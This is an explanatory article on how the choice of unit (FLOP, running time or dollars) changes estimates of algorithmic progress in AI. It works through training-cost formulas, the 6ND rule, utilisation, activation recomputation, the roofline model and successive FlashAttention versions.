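# FLOP, Running Time or Dollars: How the Cost Unit Changes Estimates of Algorithmic Progress in AI

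## What does it mean to say that AI algorithms have become more efficient?

Algorithmic progress in AI is improvement in the methods people use to build and run AI systems, as opposed to the purchase of more or better chips. Researchers usually express it as a reduction in the resources needed to match the performance of an older system. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) made this comparison for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and found that by 2019 a newer design could match its accuracy with 44 times fewer arithmetic operations.

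The resources used in training can be measured in operations, hours or dollars, and the same history gives a different rate of progress in each unit. Hernandez and Brown found that the number of operations needed to reach a higher level of accuracy, that of the 2015 classifier ResNet-50, fell tenfold in about four years. Entrants in a public contest called DawnBench cut the dollar cost of training to the same target from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in a much shorter time. The figures are compatible because the dollar figure also reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips.

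Forecasters want to know how fast algorithms are improving because better algorithms let the same chips achieve more. Many of them multiply the amount of computation by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". In the Gradient Updates newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, Anson Ho argues that fast progress would let the leading laboratories reach a given capability much sooner, and would let others follow soon afterwards, including people who might misuse it. His best guess is that training efficiency improves around 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* that the cost of training the largest models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, an increase that only very well-funded organisations can sustain. Efficiency gains help other organisations afford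 to match the previous year's leading models.

### Holding performance fixed

An efficiency gain is the amount an old method needs, in a stated unit such as FLOP, hours or dollars, divided by the amount a new method needs to reach the same performance. If a method needs 25 hours where its predecessor needed 100, the gain is 4× in time. "Performance" can be a score on a test or the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts data it has not seen.

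Ho describes the gain using a curve of performance against training computation. A better method moves the curve to the left, and the size of the shift is the gain. The gain is a single number only when the old and new curves are parallel, and often they are not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small language models of two designs, the LSTM, which was standard until about 2017, and the Transformer, which replaced it. In one of their comparisons, which Ho reproduces, the Transformer's advantage was 6.3× at 10¹⁵ operations and 26× at 3 × 10¹⁶, so the gain from the Transformer depends on the scale at which it is measured.

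The measured gain also depends on the choice of test. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, a forum post, gives the example of a developer adding artificial training data that is mostly computer code. The developer will probably find a larger gain on HumanEval, a programming test, than on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The estimate also depends on when the older model's training stopped. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through its data, but it had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 passes, close to its final 79.1%. Hernandez and Brown calculate that if training had stopped there, their estimated gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

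Some improvements fall outside the definition. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, works only with text, and no amount of extra computation would have enabled it to interpret pictures. When a model gains a new ability like this, there is no earlier resource requirement to compare with, so a measure of efficiency can only track how fast the resources needed for that ability fall afterwards.

### From operations to hours and dollars

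Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Inference means using the finished model. The two use separate resources, so their efficiency gains are measured separately, though the gains can be close. ShuffleNet, an image classifier from 2017, matched AlexNet's accuracy with a 21× efficiency gain in training and, by OpenAI's figures, an 18× gain in inference.

The basic unit for both is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. Chips often carry out a multiplication and an addition as a single instruction, which is usually counted as two FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page follows this convention. Let C be the total number of FLOP in a run.

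A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Its peak throughput, P, is the highest speed its maker states for a given number format. The H100, a widely used Nvidia data-centre chip, has a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in the 16-bit format BF16, according to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page. That figure assumes the chip can skip certain zeros. Without that assumption, the peak is half as high, about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

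Real runs fall well short of the peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of the peak that a run achieves is its utilisation, U. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady training on Nvidia's B300 chips, and 18% once the average includes warm-up after restarts. Both Beam figures are for "model FLOP utilisation", or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines this as the number of tokens (word fragments) a run processes per second, multiplied by the FLOP the model requires per token and divided by the peak for the number format in use. MFU excludes operations that a run repeats only to save memory. If U excludes them, C must exclude them too for the two to be used in the same formula.

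With n chips at work, a run proceeds at n × P × U operations per second. Its wall-clock time, from start to finish, is therefore

time in seconds = C / (n × P × U)

and dividing by 3,600 gives hours. Researchers often use this identity backwards, to work out FLOP that a developer never published. OpenAI stated that it had trained its image model iGPT-L for about 2,500 V100-days, meaning 2,500 days on a single chip of that type or the equivalent spread over many. Epoch AI multiplies this by 86,400 seconds a day, a peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and arrives at 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

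To get to money, count chip-hours: one chip in use for one hour. A run takes n times as many chip-hours as hours, so n drops out. Multiply by the rent r for a chip-hour, as Cottier and colleagues do in the simplest of their cost models, and the result is

cost in dollars = C × r / (3,600 × P × U)

Doubling the number of chips halves wall-clock time and leaves the dollar cost unchanged, as long as utilisation doesn't fall. A shorter wall-clock time is therefore evidence of better software only if the hardware stayed the same.

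Rental prices are a convenient way to estimate training costs, but large developers often own their chips or have private agreements. Cottier and colleagues instead added up the cost of each run's energy and the value its hardware lost during training, and got about half the cost implied by public rental prices. For OpenAI's GPT-4, their method gives $40 million, whereas buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million. Neither figure includes staff or the experiments before the final run.

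### One run, three gains

A hypothetical training run requires 10²¹ FLOP and uses 8 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, the chips together run at 3.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the run takes 312,500 seconds, or about 87 hours. That is 694 chip-hours, which cost about $2,080 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

Later, a better method reaches the same performance with half the FLOP. Better software has also raised utilisation on the same chips to 50%, and rent has fallen to $2.

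| | Old run | New run | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 10²¹ | 5 × 10²⁰ | 2× |
| Wall-clock time | 87 hours | 35 hours | 2.5× |
| Dollars | $2,080 | $556 | 3.75× |

The gain in time is the 2× from fewer operations multiplied by 1.25× from higher utilisation (50/40). The gain in dollars is the gain in time multiplied by 1.5× from cheaper rent (3/2). If the chips had also changed, the gain in time would have been further multiplied by the ratio of new to old peak throughput.

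Because the factors multiply, their annual percentages do not add up to the total. If the changes took two years, the three factors correspond to growth of 41%, 12% and 22% a year, which sum to about 75%, but the dollar gain grew by 94% a year. Logarithms do add: ln 2 + ln 1.25 + ln 1.5 = 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.41 = 1.32, which is ln 3.75. On that scale, the saving in FLOP makes up 52% of the dollar gain, utilisation 17% and rent 31%. Progress is also commonly stated as the time in which cost halves, which here is 24 months in FLOP, 18 months in running time and just under 13 months in dollars.

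The example's least dependable assumption is that rent falls. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. If rent rose by that proportion in the example, the dollar gain would be about 1.8×, less than the gain in FLOP. The market seems to have softened since then. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of supply. Rent at any one moment also depends on how it is measured. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. An analyst who priced the old run at the advertised rate and the new run at the completed one would find a gain of 1.29× even if nothing had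 improved.

The FLOP figure can be wrong in a similar way. Suppose the developer publishes only chip-hours, and an analyst who does not know that utilisation has risen assumes 40% for both runs. The analyst would then estimate that the new run used 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and that the gain in FLOP was 2.5×. Where possible, Epoch AI prefers to count operations from the model's design and the amount of training data, because estimates from hardware usually require a guess about utilisation.

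### Which of these gains is algorithmic?

Few people would call the whole 3.75× gain algorithmic, since part of it comes from a change in a market price. OpenAI defines algorithmic efficiency as a reduction in the compute needed to train a specific capability, which gives a gain of 2×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes a broader view from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who also counts ways of running a model more efficiently on its hardware among the field's "compute multipliers". Including those gives 2.5×.

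One good argument for the wider definition is that developers can shorten a run without saving any FLOP, by raising utilisation or by storing numbers in fewer bits. Hans Gundlach's *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) adds that people ultimately care about time, energy and cost. The argument for the narrower definition is that counting FLOP separates the method from the machine it runs on. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* treats the two definitions as equally valid, but its rough estimates under each differ widely. Some four years after GPT-3, a model of that level needed about 170 times fewer FLOP, but over 400 times fewer chip-hours after adjustment for the speed of the chips. We can call the improvement from using fewer operations the FLOP gain, and the improvement from carrying out operations faster on the same chips the non-FLOP gain. In the invented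 example, these are 2× and 1.25× respectively.

Byrnes shows that even the non-FLOP part depends on what one holds fixed. He imagines a company that trains at 60% utilisation and then buys more chips. The larger cluster is harder to keep busy, so utilisation drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work is a 1.5× gain on the larger cluster but no gain from one year to the next, because utilisation ended where it began. Such gains are also limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a run that starts at 40% can gain at most 2.5× from this source.

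Either definition works if computing power is measured in the matching unit. Suppose the developer in the invented example keeps paying for 694 chip-hours after the improvements. At 50% utilisation the chips now perform 1.25 times as many operations, and each operation achieves twice as much, so the run achieves as much as 2.5 old ones. Counting chip-hours gives the same answer, because their number is unchanged and each achieves 2.5 times as much. But an analyst who multiplies the 1.25× growth in operations by the 2.5× gain per chip-hour gets 3.1×, which counts the improvement in utilisation twice. Byrnes suspects that some of the fastest claimed rates of algorithmic progress contain this mistake.

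## Why do most estimates count FLOP, and what does the count contain?

Computer scientists have long judged algorithms by how many operations they need. A good sorting algorithm, for example, has an operation count that grows slowly as the list gets longer, whatever machine runs it. Hernandez and Brown applied this idea to AI. Hardware trends were already fairly easy to quantify, so they wanted a measure of algorithms alone, which ruled out the dollar cost of training. They preferred FLOP to other technical measures, such as parameter count, because their own research had usually been limited by arithmetic rather than by memory or communication between chips.

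The 44× reduction in training FLOP for AlexNet-level accuracy from 2012 to 2019 means that the FLOP required halved every 16 months. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years, gives an 11× improvement over the same seven years. By this measure, algorithms did more than hardware to make such a classifier cheaper to train.

To get the 44× figure, Hernandez and Brown retrained a series of published classifiers from public code. For each one, they multiplied the FLOP needed per image, the number of images in one pass through the data, and the number of passes needed to match AlexNet. EfficientNet-b0, the 2019 design behind the figure, needed 1/22 as many passes as AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. OpenAI's table of results implies that the total fell from about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 6 × 10¹⁵.

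The measurement is sensitive to details of the training recipe. Many of the newer classifiers at first reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly 31 passes, when the recipe cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) tenfold. Hernandez and Brown made the cuts gradual for every model except AlexNet, which often raised the measured gain two- to fourfold.

### The estimate for language models

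Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, produced the best-known estimate for text. Instead of retraining old models, they gathered test results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, most of them already published, and fitted a curve to them. The curve starts from a known scaling law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and the other letters are constants. More parameters or more data reduce the loss. Ho and colleagues then let each parameter and each token count for more every year, at rates estimated from the data. Training FLOP are roughly proportional to N × D, so the FLOP needed for a given loss fall at the sum of the two rates. For instance, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, the FLOP needed would halve every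 8 months.

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Extended over 2014 to 2023, the trend implies that better algorithms improved performance by the same amount as a 22,000-fold increase in compute. There are reasons to doubt such a large figure. Ho and colleagues did not observe a gain of even 10,000× anywhere in their data, and their method cannot separate better algorithms from better training text.

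In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000×. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced its newer components with older ones, and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than 2×. All the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, together reduced it by 7.9×, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7×. Including published estimates for innovations they did not test brought the total to about 76×.

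*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* explains the gap by arguing that the largest gains grow with the size of the training run. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for 2023, raises the total to 3,360×. This is the product of 352× from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7× from the "Chinchilla" rule (a better way of dividing compute between parameters and data), and 2.6× from everything else. The result is still 6.5 times smaller than 22,000×, and it rests on a long extrapolation, since the largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters. The abstract on the paper's ICML page gives 6,930×, about double the figure in the revised paper.

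Even when FLOP is the unit, the rate of progress depends on the baseline model if gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token. These models appear to improve by about 63% a year when the baseline is an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as training runs grow. Their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about 2×, so the rate of progress against that baseline is zero.

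### Six operations per parameter per token

Ho and colleagues did not count operations one by one. Like most researchers, they used a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. In the forward pass, the model processes the text and makes its predictions. It multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass then computes how to adjust the parameters. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, this requires two calculations for each layer, one for the changes to its own parameters and one for the error signal passed to the previous layer. Each takes about as many FLOP as the layer's forward pass, so the backward pass adds about 4 FLOP per parameter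 per token, for a total of 6.

The original Transformer, a translation model from 2017, shows how accurate the rule is. It had 213 million parameters and trained for 300,000 steps on batches of 25,000 tokens, or 7.5 billion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 2.13 × 10⁸ × 7.5 × 10⁹ = 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸, so the rule's estimate is 38% too high. Nearly all of the difference comes from about 62 million "embedding" parameters, which convert words into lists of numbers. The model looks these up in a table, which takes no arithmetic. Without them, the rule gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸.

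Embeddings make up less than 1% of a model as large as GPT-3, so the problem mostly affects small models. It has still caused confusion. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left embeddings out of N, whereas the later work behind the Chinchilla rule included them. Gundlach and colleagues list the omission among the reasons Kaplan's advice on dividing compute between parameters and data was wrong. Part of the 3.7× gain from the Chinchilla rule may therefore come from correcting how parameters were counted.

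The rule also leaves out part of the work of attention, the step in which a Transformer relates each token to the others in its context. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) includes it by replacing 6N with

6N + 12 × L × H × Q × T

where L is now the number of layers, H the number of attention heads in each layer, Q the size of each head and T the length of the context in tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and a context of 2,048 tokens, the extra term adds less than 3%. If the same model trained on contexts of 131,072 tokens, the term would be 1.8 times as large as 6N, and the simple rule would miss almost two-thirds of the operations.

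The simple rule is still used where contexts are short enough for attention to add little to the total. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, counts 6 FLOP per token for each parameter active on that token. It omits the attention term because attention made up only about 2% of the total in the main stage of training.

*ELECTRA* (2020), a paper on a language model of that name, assumes that the backward pass takes as many FLOP as the forward pass, which gives 4 FLOP per parameter instead of 6. The choice doesn't affect a comparison if an analyst applies the same convention to both models, since an efficiency gain is a ratio and constant factors cancel. But an analyst who copies one figure from a paper that counts 6 and another from a paper that counts 4 will find a false 1.5× gain or loss.

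### Working back from chip-hours

Many developers publish neither N nor D, so analysts often have to estimate FLOP from chip-hours and an assumed utilisation, as with iGPT-L. OpenAI used this method for some of the models in *AI and Compute*, its 2018 analysis of training runs, and assumed a utilisation of 33%. Epoch AI has recommended 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks.

For a single model, the error is usually tolerable. Where Epoch AI could apply both methods to the same model, the results differed by no more than 1.7×, which is about six months of algorithmic progress at the rate Ho and colleagues estimate. The uncertainty grows if the number format is also unknown. The developers of MedBERT, a medical language model, reported training it for a week on one V100 chip, but did not give the number format or say whether they had used the chip's specialised matrix units.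 Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

Random errors like these partly cancel out over many models, but analysts who miss a steady rise in utilisation will overstate the FLOP gain, as in the invented example. The figure can then include improvements in how people run the hardware, even though it is supposed to exclude hardware.

Epoch AI tried to measure the operations in training directly with several profilers, which are programs that record what a chip does, and found that they often overcounted or undercounted.

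### Operations required and operations executed

The 6ND rule counts the operations that a model requires, but chips often execute more. During the forward pass, each layer produces intermediate results called activations, which the backward pass needs later. In a large model, these can take up more memory than the chips have, so developers often discard most of them and calculate them again during the backward pass. This amounts to a second forward pass, which adds 2 FLOP per parameter per token and raises the total from the required 6 to 8.

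Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, found that this lengthened training by 30–40%. Their team at Nvidia developed an alternative. It divides the activations more evenly among the chips and recomputes only those that occupy a lot of memory but take little arithmetic to restore. For a model of GPT-3's size, this selective recomputation adds less than 3% to the required operations. They compared the two methods on 64 of Nvidia's A100 chips:

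| | Full recomputation | Selective recomputation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP required, per parameter per token | 6 | 6 | 1× |
| FLOP executed, per parameter per token | 8 | about 6.2 | 1.3× |
| Time per training step | 18.13 seconds | 13.75 seconds | 1.32× |

The required FLOP did not change, so by that count the whole speed-up is a non-FLOP gain. If we count executed FLOP instead, nearly all of it is a FLOP gain, because a quarter of the operations executed under the old method were repeats. The chips executed operations at nearly the same rate under both methods, roughly 52% of their peak under the old one and 53% under the new one.

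Required FLOP is the better basis for comparing algorithms because it depends only on the model and its data. The 6ND rule gives this count. An estimate based on chip-hours can also include the repeated operations, depending on how the analyst calculated the utilisation. Two estimates of the same run can therefore differ by a third even if the arithmetic in both is correct.

### The case for ignoring the machine

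Despite these complications, FLOP has advantages. *ELECTRA* uses it because it is "agnostic to the particular hardware" and to low-level optimisation. Researchers can compare a model trained on 2012 chips with one trained on 2023 chips without finding a machine that runs both. They can also calculate FLOP from a paper that describes the model and its training data, even if it doesn't mention the hardware. Ho and colleagues could hardly have included so many models if they had needed comparable running times for all of them.

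FLOP is also the unit of the data on computing power that forecasters want to combine with algorithmic progress. *AI and Compute* had found that the FLOP used in the largest training runs grew 300,000× between 2012 and 2018. Hernandez and Brown multiplied this by the 25× efficiency gain they had measured up to 2018, and estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million times. Because both factors are measured in FLOP, multiplying them does not count any improvement twice.

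Running time depends on the chip, the software framework and the programmer's skill, so a good method with a poor implementation can look worse than it is.

### Fewer operations without less time

The main objection to FLOP is that the number of operations can be a poor guide to how long a computation takes. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021), in *The Efficiency Misnomer*, show that FLOP, parameters and speed can rank the same models differently. One of their examples is the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. Larger patches mean fewer tokens and less work, but the layer that reads the patches needs more parameters. Dehghani and colleagues measured four versions on Google's TPU chips:

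| Patch size in pixels | Parameters (millions) | FLOP per image (billions) | Time per image (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 × 16 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 × 32 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 × 64 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

The version with 8 × 8 patches has the fewest parameters but needs the most FLOP and the most time. FLOP and time agree on the order of the four models, though they disagree on the size of the differences. Going from 8 × 8 to 16 × 16 patches cuts FLOP by 4.5× and time by 5.5×. Going from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 cuts FLOP by 4.8× but time by only 3.5×. (These ratios compare costs only. They are not efficiency gains, because the comparison does not hold accuracy fixed.)

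The disagreement can be much worse. Weight decomposition replaces one large table of parameters with several smaller ones. Dehghani and colleagues cite work in which it reduced a network's FLOP by 75%. On GPUs, however, it can make a network slower, because these chips handle one large matrix multiplication more efficiently than several small ones. When most of a network's parameters are zero, a program can in principle skip the zeros, but current chips take far longer to fetch numbers from memory than to multiply them, so skipping reduces running time much less than it reduces FLOP. *The Framework Tax* (2023) warns that FLOP counts often fail to predict efficiency in practice, in part because chips can carry out some operations in parallel more easily than others.

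This criticism bears on the 44× figure, since EfficientNet's designers used an automated search to find designs that need few FLOP. Dehghani and colleagues found that EfficientNets were among the most accurate image classifiers for a given number of FLOP or parameters. When they ranked the models by speed on a V100 chip, a rival design, the Swin Transformer, ranked above EfficientNets, which were slower at a similar number of FLOP.

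EfficientNet-b0 uses half as many FLOP per pass as AlexNet, but each pass may take more than half the time, so the gain over AlexNet may be smaller in time than in FLOP. If each pass took as long as one of AlexNet's on the same machine, the gain in time would be 22×, all of it from needing fewer passes. If its passes took longer, the gain would be less than 22×. Hernandez and Brown did not time the models, so the actual gain in time is unknown.

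Counting FLOP can also understate progress. A Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, whereas an LSTM must process them one after another, which makes it hard to use a large chip's full capacity. The move from LSTMs to Transformers therefore probably reduced training time by a larger factor than it reduced FLOP. Dehghani and colleagues note that the different measures usually move together within a single family of models, so FLOP is safest for comparing similar designs, but estimates of progress over a decade have to compare very different ones.

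Hernandez and Brown give several reasons why their 44× estimate could be too low, including that it excludes gains from lower-precision arithmetic, higher utilisation and better kernels. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* makes the same point about language models, citing FlashAttention, a way of computing attention that reduces running time but leaves the FLOP count unchanged.

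## Which software improvements save time without saving FLOP?

A chip must move numbers close to its arithmetic units before it can calculate with them, and space there is limited. On Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, main memory holds 40 to 80 GB and delivers 1.5 to 2 TB per second. The fast on-chip memory delivers about 19 TB per second but holds only about 20 MB. A kernel, the program for one step of a computation, loads its inputs from main memory, calculates, and writes the results back. If moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic, the arithmetic units sit idle for part of the time. A programmer can then shorten the run by moving less data, without reducing the number of operations.

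### When memory sets the speed

The balance between the two depends on a kernel's arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOP it performs for each byte it moves to or from main memory. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2009), in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple model, using the name "operational intensity":

attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak throughput) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

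On a graph of speed against intensity, this limit climbs at first and then runs flat, like the outline of a roof. A kernel under the slope is memory-bound, and faster arithmetic would not help it. A kernel under the flat part is compute-bound. The two parts meet where intensity equals peak throughput divided by bandwidth. For the H100, NVIDIA gives a bandwidth of 3.35 TB per second, and the BF16 peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, so the break-even intensity is

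989 × 10¹² / (3.35 × 10¹²) ≈ 295 FLOP per byte

A kernel that performs 30 FLOP per byte can therefore reach at most about a tenth of the chip's peak.

Large matrix multiplications are well above the break-even. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ FLOP. In a 16-bit format, reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6n² bytes, so the intensity can be as high as n/3, or about 1,365 for n = 4,096. Adding two lists of numbers is far below the break-even. Each addition reads four bytes and writes two, so the intensity is 1/6 and the operation can reach at most 0.06% of the H100's peak.

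Newer chips tend to have a higher break-even because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. The 40 GB version of the A100 breaks even at about 208 FLOP per byte. Williams and colleagues found the same trend in two AMD processors that shared a socket design. The newer one had slightly over four times the peak throughput but the same memory bandwidth, so its break-even rose from 1.0 to 4.4 FLOP per byte. A program that is compute-bound on one chip can therefore be memory-bound on a newer one.

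### How FlashAttention works

Attention is the best-studied case. For each token, an attention head computes three lists of d numbers: a query, a key and a value. Stacked up for a text of N tokens, they form the matrices Q, K and V. The head then computes

S = QKᵀ, P = softmax(S), O = PV

Each entry of S is a score for how relevant one token is to another. The softmax takes the exponential of every score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row, so each row becomes a set of positive weights that add up to 1. The output O is an average of the values using these weights.

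A standard implementation computes S and writes it to main memory, reads S back to compute P and writes that out too, then reads P to compute O. The problem is that S and P are large, with N × N entries each. In GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with N = 1,024 and d = 64, each has about a million entries per head, 16 times as many as Q, K or V.

Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, avoid writing either matrix to main memory. Their kernel cuts Q, K and V into blocks small enough for the fast memory, a technique called tiling, and computes the scores for one pair of blocks at a time. The obstacle is the softmax, since its divisor depends on the whole row and the kernel has seen only part of it. The solution is to keep two running figures for each row: the largest score so far, m, and the sum of exponentials so far, ℓ. (Subtracting the largest score before taking exponentials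 stops them from growing too big for the number format.) When a new block of scores s arrives, the kernel updates both:

m_new = max(m_old, largest s in the block)

ℓ_new = e^(m_old − m_new) × ℓ_old + sum of e^(s − m_new)

Suppose a row's first block contains the scores 1 and 3. The running maximum m is then 3, and the running sum of exponentials ℓ is e⁻² + 1 = 1.135. The second block contains 2 and 5, so m rises to 5 and ℓ becomes e⁻² × 1.135 + e⁻³ + 1 = 1.203, the same value as if all four scores were processed at once. The kernel also multiplies its partial output by e⁻², so the final result is exact.

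The backward pass needs P again. The kernel keeps the running figures for each row and recomputes P block by block in fast memory instead of storing it. Recomputing activations, as Korthikanti and colleagues do, normally takes extra time to save memory. Here it saves both time and memory, because the chip can recompute P faster than it could fetch the stored matrix.

Dao and colleagues timed a forward and backward pass of attention on an A100, with 16 heads of size 64 and a batch of 64 texts of 1,024 tokens:

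| | Standard attention | FlashAttention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 | 1.13× more |
| Data moved to and from main memory (GB) | 35.3 | 4.4 | 8× less |
| Time (milliseconds) | 35.1 | 11.7 | 3× less |

The new method finishes in a third of the time, a 3× efficiency gain. The gain is 1× when measured in the FLOP the model requires, and 0.89× when measured in the FLOP the chip executes, because the new method performs more operations.

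The FLOP figures in this comparison look too low for a benchmark of that size. Under the formula that *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) uses for similar tests, FlashAttention would need about 960 billion operations. The standard method would need about 825 billion because it does one fewer matrix multiplication. The ratio between the methods barely changes, but the higher counts fit the roofline model much better. With these counts, the standard method performs about 23 FLOP per byte, far below the A100's break-even point of 208, and FlashAttention performs about 220, just above it.

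Earlier attempts to speed up attention cut FLOP by approximating the scores, but many saved little or no time. On Long Range Arena, a set of tests with texts of 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, FlashAttention ran 2.4× faster than standard attention. The speedup was 1.3× for Reformer and 1.8× for Performer, both approximate methods. Of these earlier methods, only Linformer was faster than FlashAttention, at 2.5×, and its average accuracy was 54.9% against FlashAttention's 59.8%. Cutting FLOP does save time when the kernel's design also accounts for memory access. Dao and colleagues made a version of FlashAttention that skips whole blocks of scores, and its running time fell roughly in proportion to the number of blocks skipped.

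For whole training runs, the gains varied widely. On the language model BERT-large, trained on texts of 512 tokens, FlashAttention cut the time to a fixed accuracy from 20.0 to 17.4 minutes, a gain of 15% over Nvidia's record-setting code. Compared with Hugging Face's widely used implementation, it cut training from 9.5 days to 2.7 on the small version of GPT-2 and from 21.0 days to 6.9 on the medium version, which is the source of the often-quoted 3×. But Nvidia's Megatron-LM software already trained the small model in 4.7 days, so the gain over it was only 1.7×. All three programs reached the same quality, so the choice of old software alone changes the measured gain by a factor of two.

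### A new version for each chip

The first FlashAttention still left much of the A100 idle. Hazy Research's *FlashAttention-2* (2023), a post from the Stanford group behind it, puts its best speed at 124 trillion FLOP/s, or 40% of the peak. Three later versions raised the speed, mostly by adapting the method to particular hardware:

| Version | Chip | Best attention speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
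|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention | A100 | 124 | 40% |
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 | 34% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 840 | 85% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

FlashAttention-2 divides the work more evenly than the first version, which gave each of an A100's 108 processors a whole attention head and left some idle when texts were long and batches small. The new version splits single heads across processors. It also removes some operations outside the matrix multiplications. A FLOP count gives these operations the same weight as those in matrix multiplication, but the A100 can perform 312 trillion FLOP/s in matrix multiplication and only 19.5 trillion in other arithmetic, so each of them takes 16 times as long.

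On the H100, the same code used only about a third of the peak. Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues (2024), in *FlashAttention-3*, traced part of the problem to the exponentials in the softmax. With heads of size 128, the forward pass needs 512 matrix operations for every exponential, but the chip computes exponentials 256 times more slowly, so they can take half as long as all the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-3 has one group of threads compute exponentials while another multiplies matrices. The forward pass became 1.5 to 2 times faster in most tests on the same chip. (An 8-bit mode is faster still, but that gain comes partly from the number format.)

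The imbalance is worse on Nvidia's next-generation B200, which more than doubles the H100's speed at matrix multiplication but computes exponentials no faster per processor. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that for a typical block, the exponentials and the matrix multiplications now take 1,024 clock cycles each. Their kernel therefore computes 10–25% of the exponentials on the chip's general arithmetic units, using a polynomial that is accurate enough for 16-bit results. This replaces one slow operation with several fast ones, so it again uses more FLOP to save time. The kernel also skips most of the running softmax's corrections, making one only when it would be larger than a factor of 256. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is traffic to the chip's own fast memory, which would take 3,328 cycles against 2,560 for the matrix multiplications. FlashAttention-4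 reduces this traffic by having pairs of processors share data.

FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 because, as PyTorch explains, the new chip lacks the matrix instruction the code relies on. Even when old code does run, it can leave most of a new chip's computing capacity unused, as FlashAttention-2 did on the H100.

This complicates any attempt to turn kernel improvements into a rate of progress. The best speed rose 13× between the first and last rows of the table. The B200's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 7.2, and higher utilisation for a factor of 1.8. FlashAttention-2 had already achieved all of that utilisation gain in 2023. Each later version improved on the code available for its chip, but utilisation was no higher in 2026 than in 2023. Byrnes's imagined company is in a similar position, because its engineers keep restoring utilisation lost in moving to a larger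 cluster.

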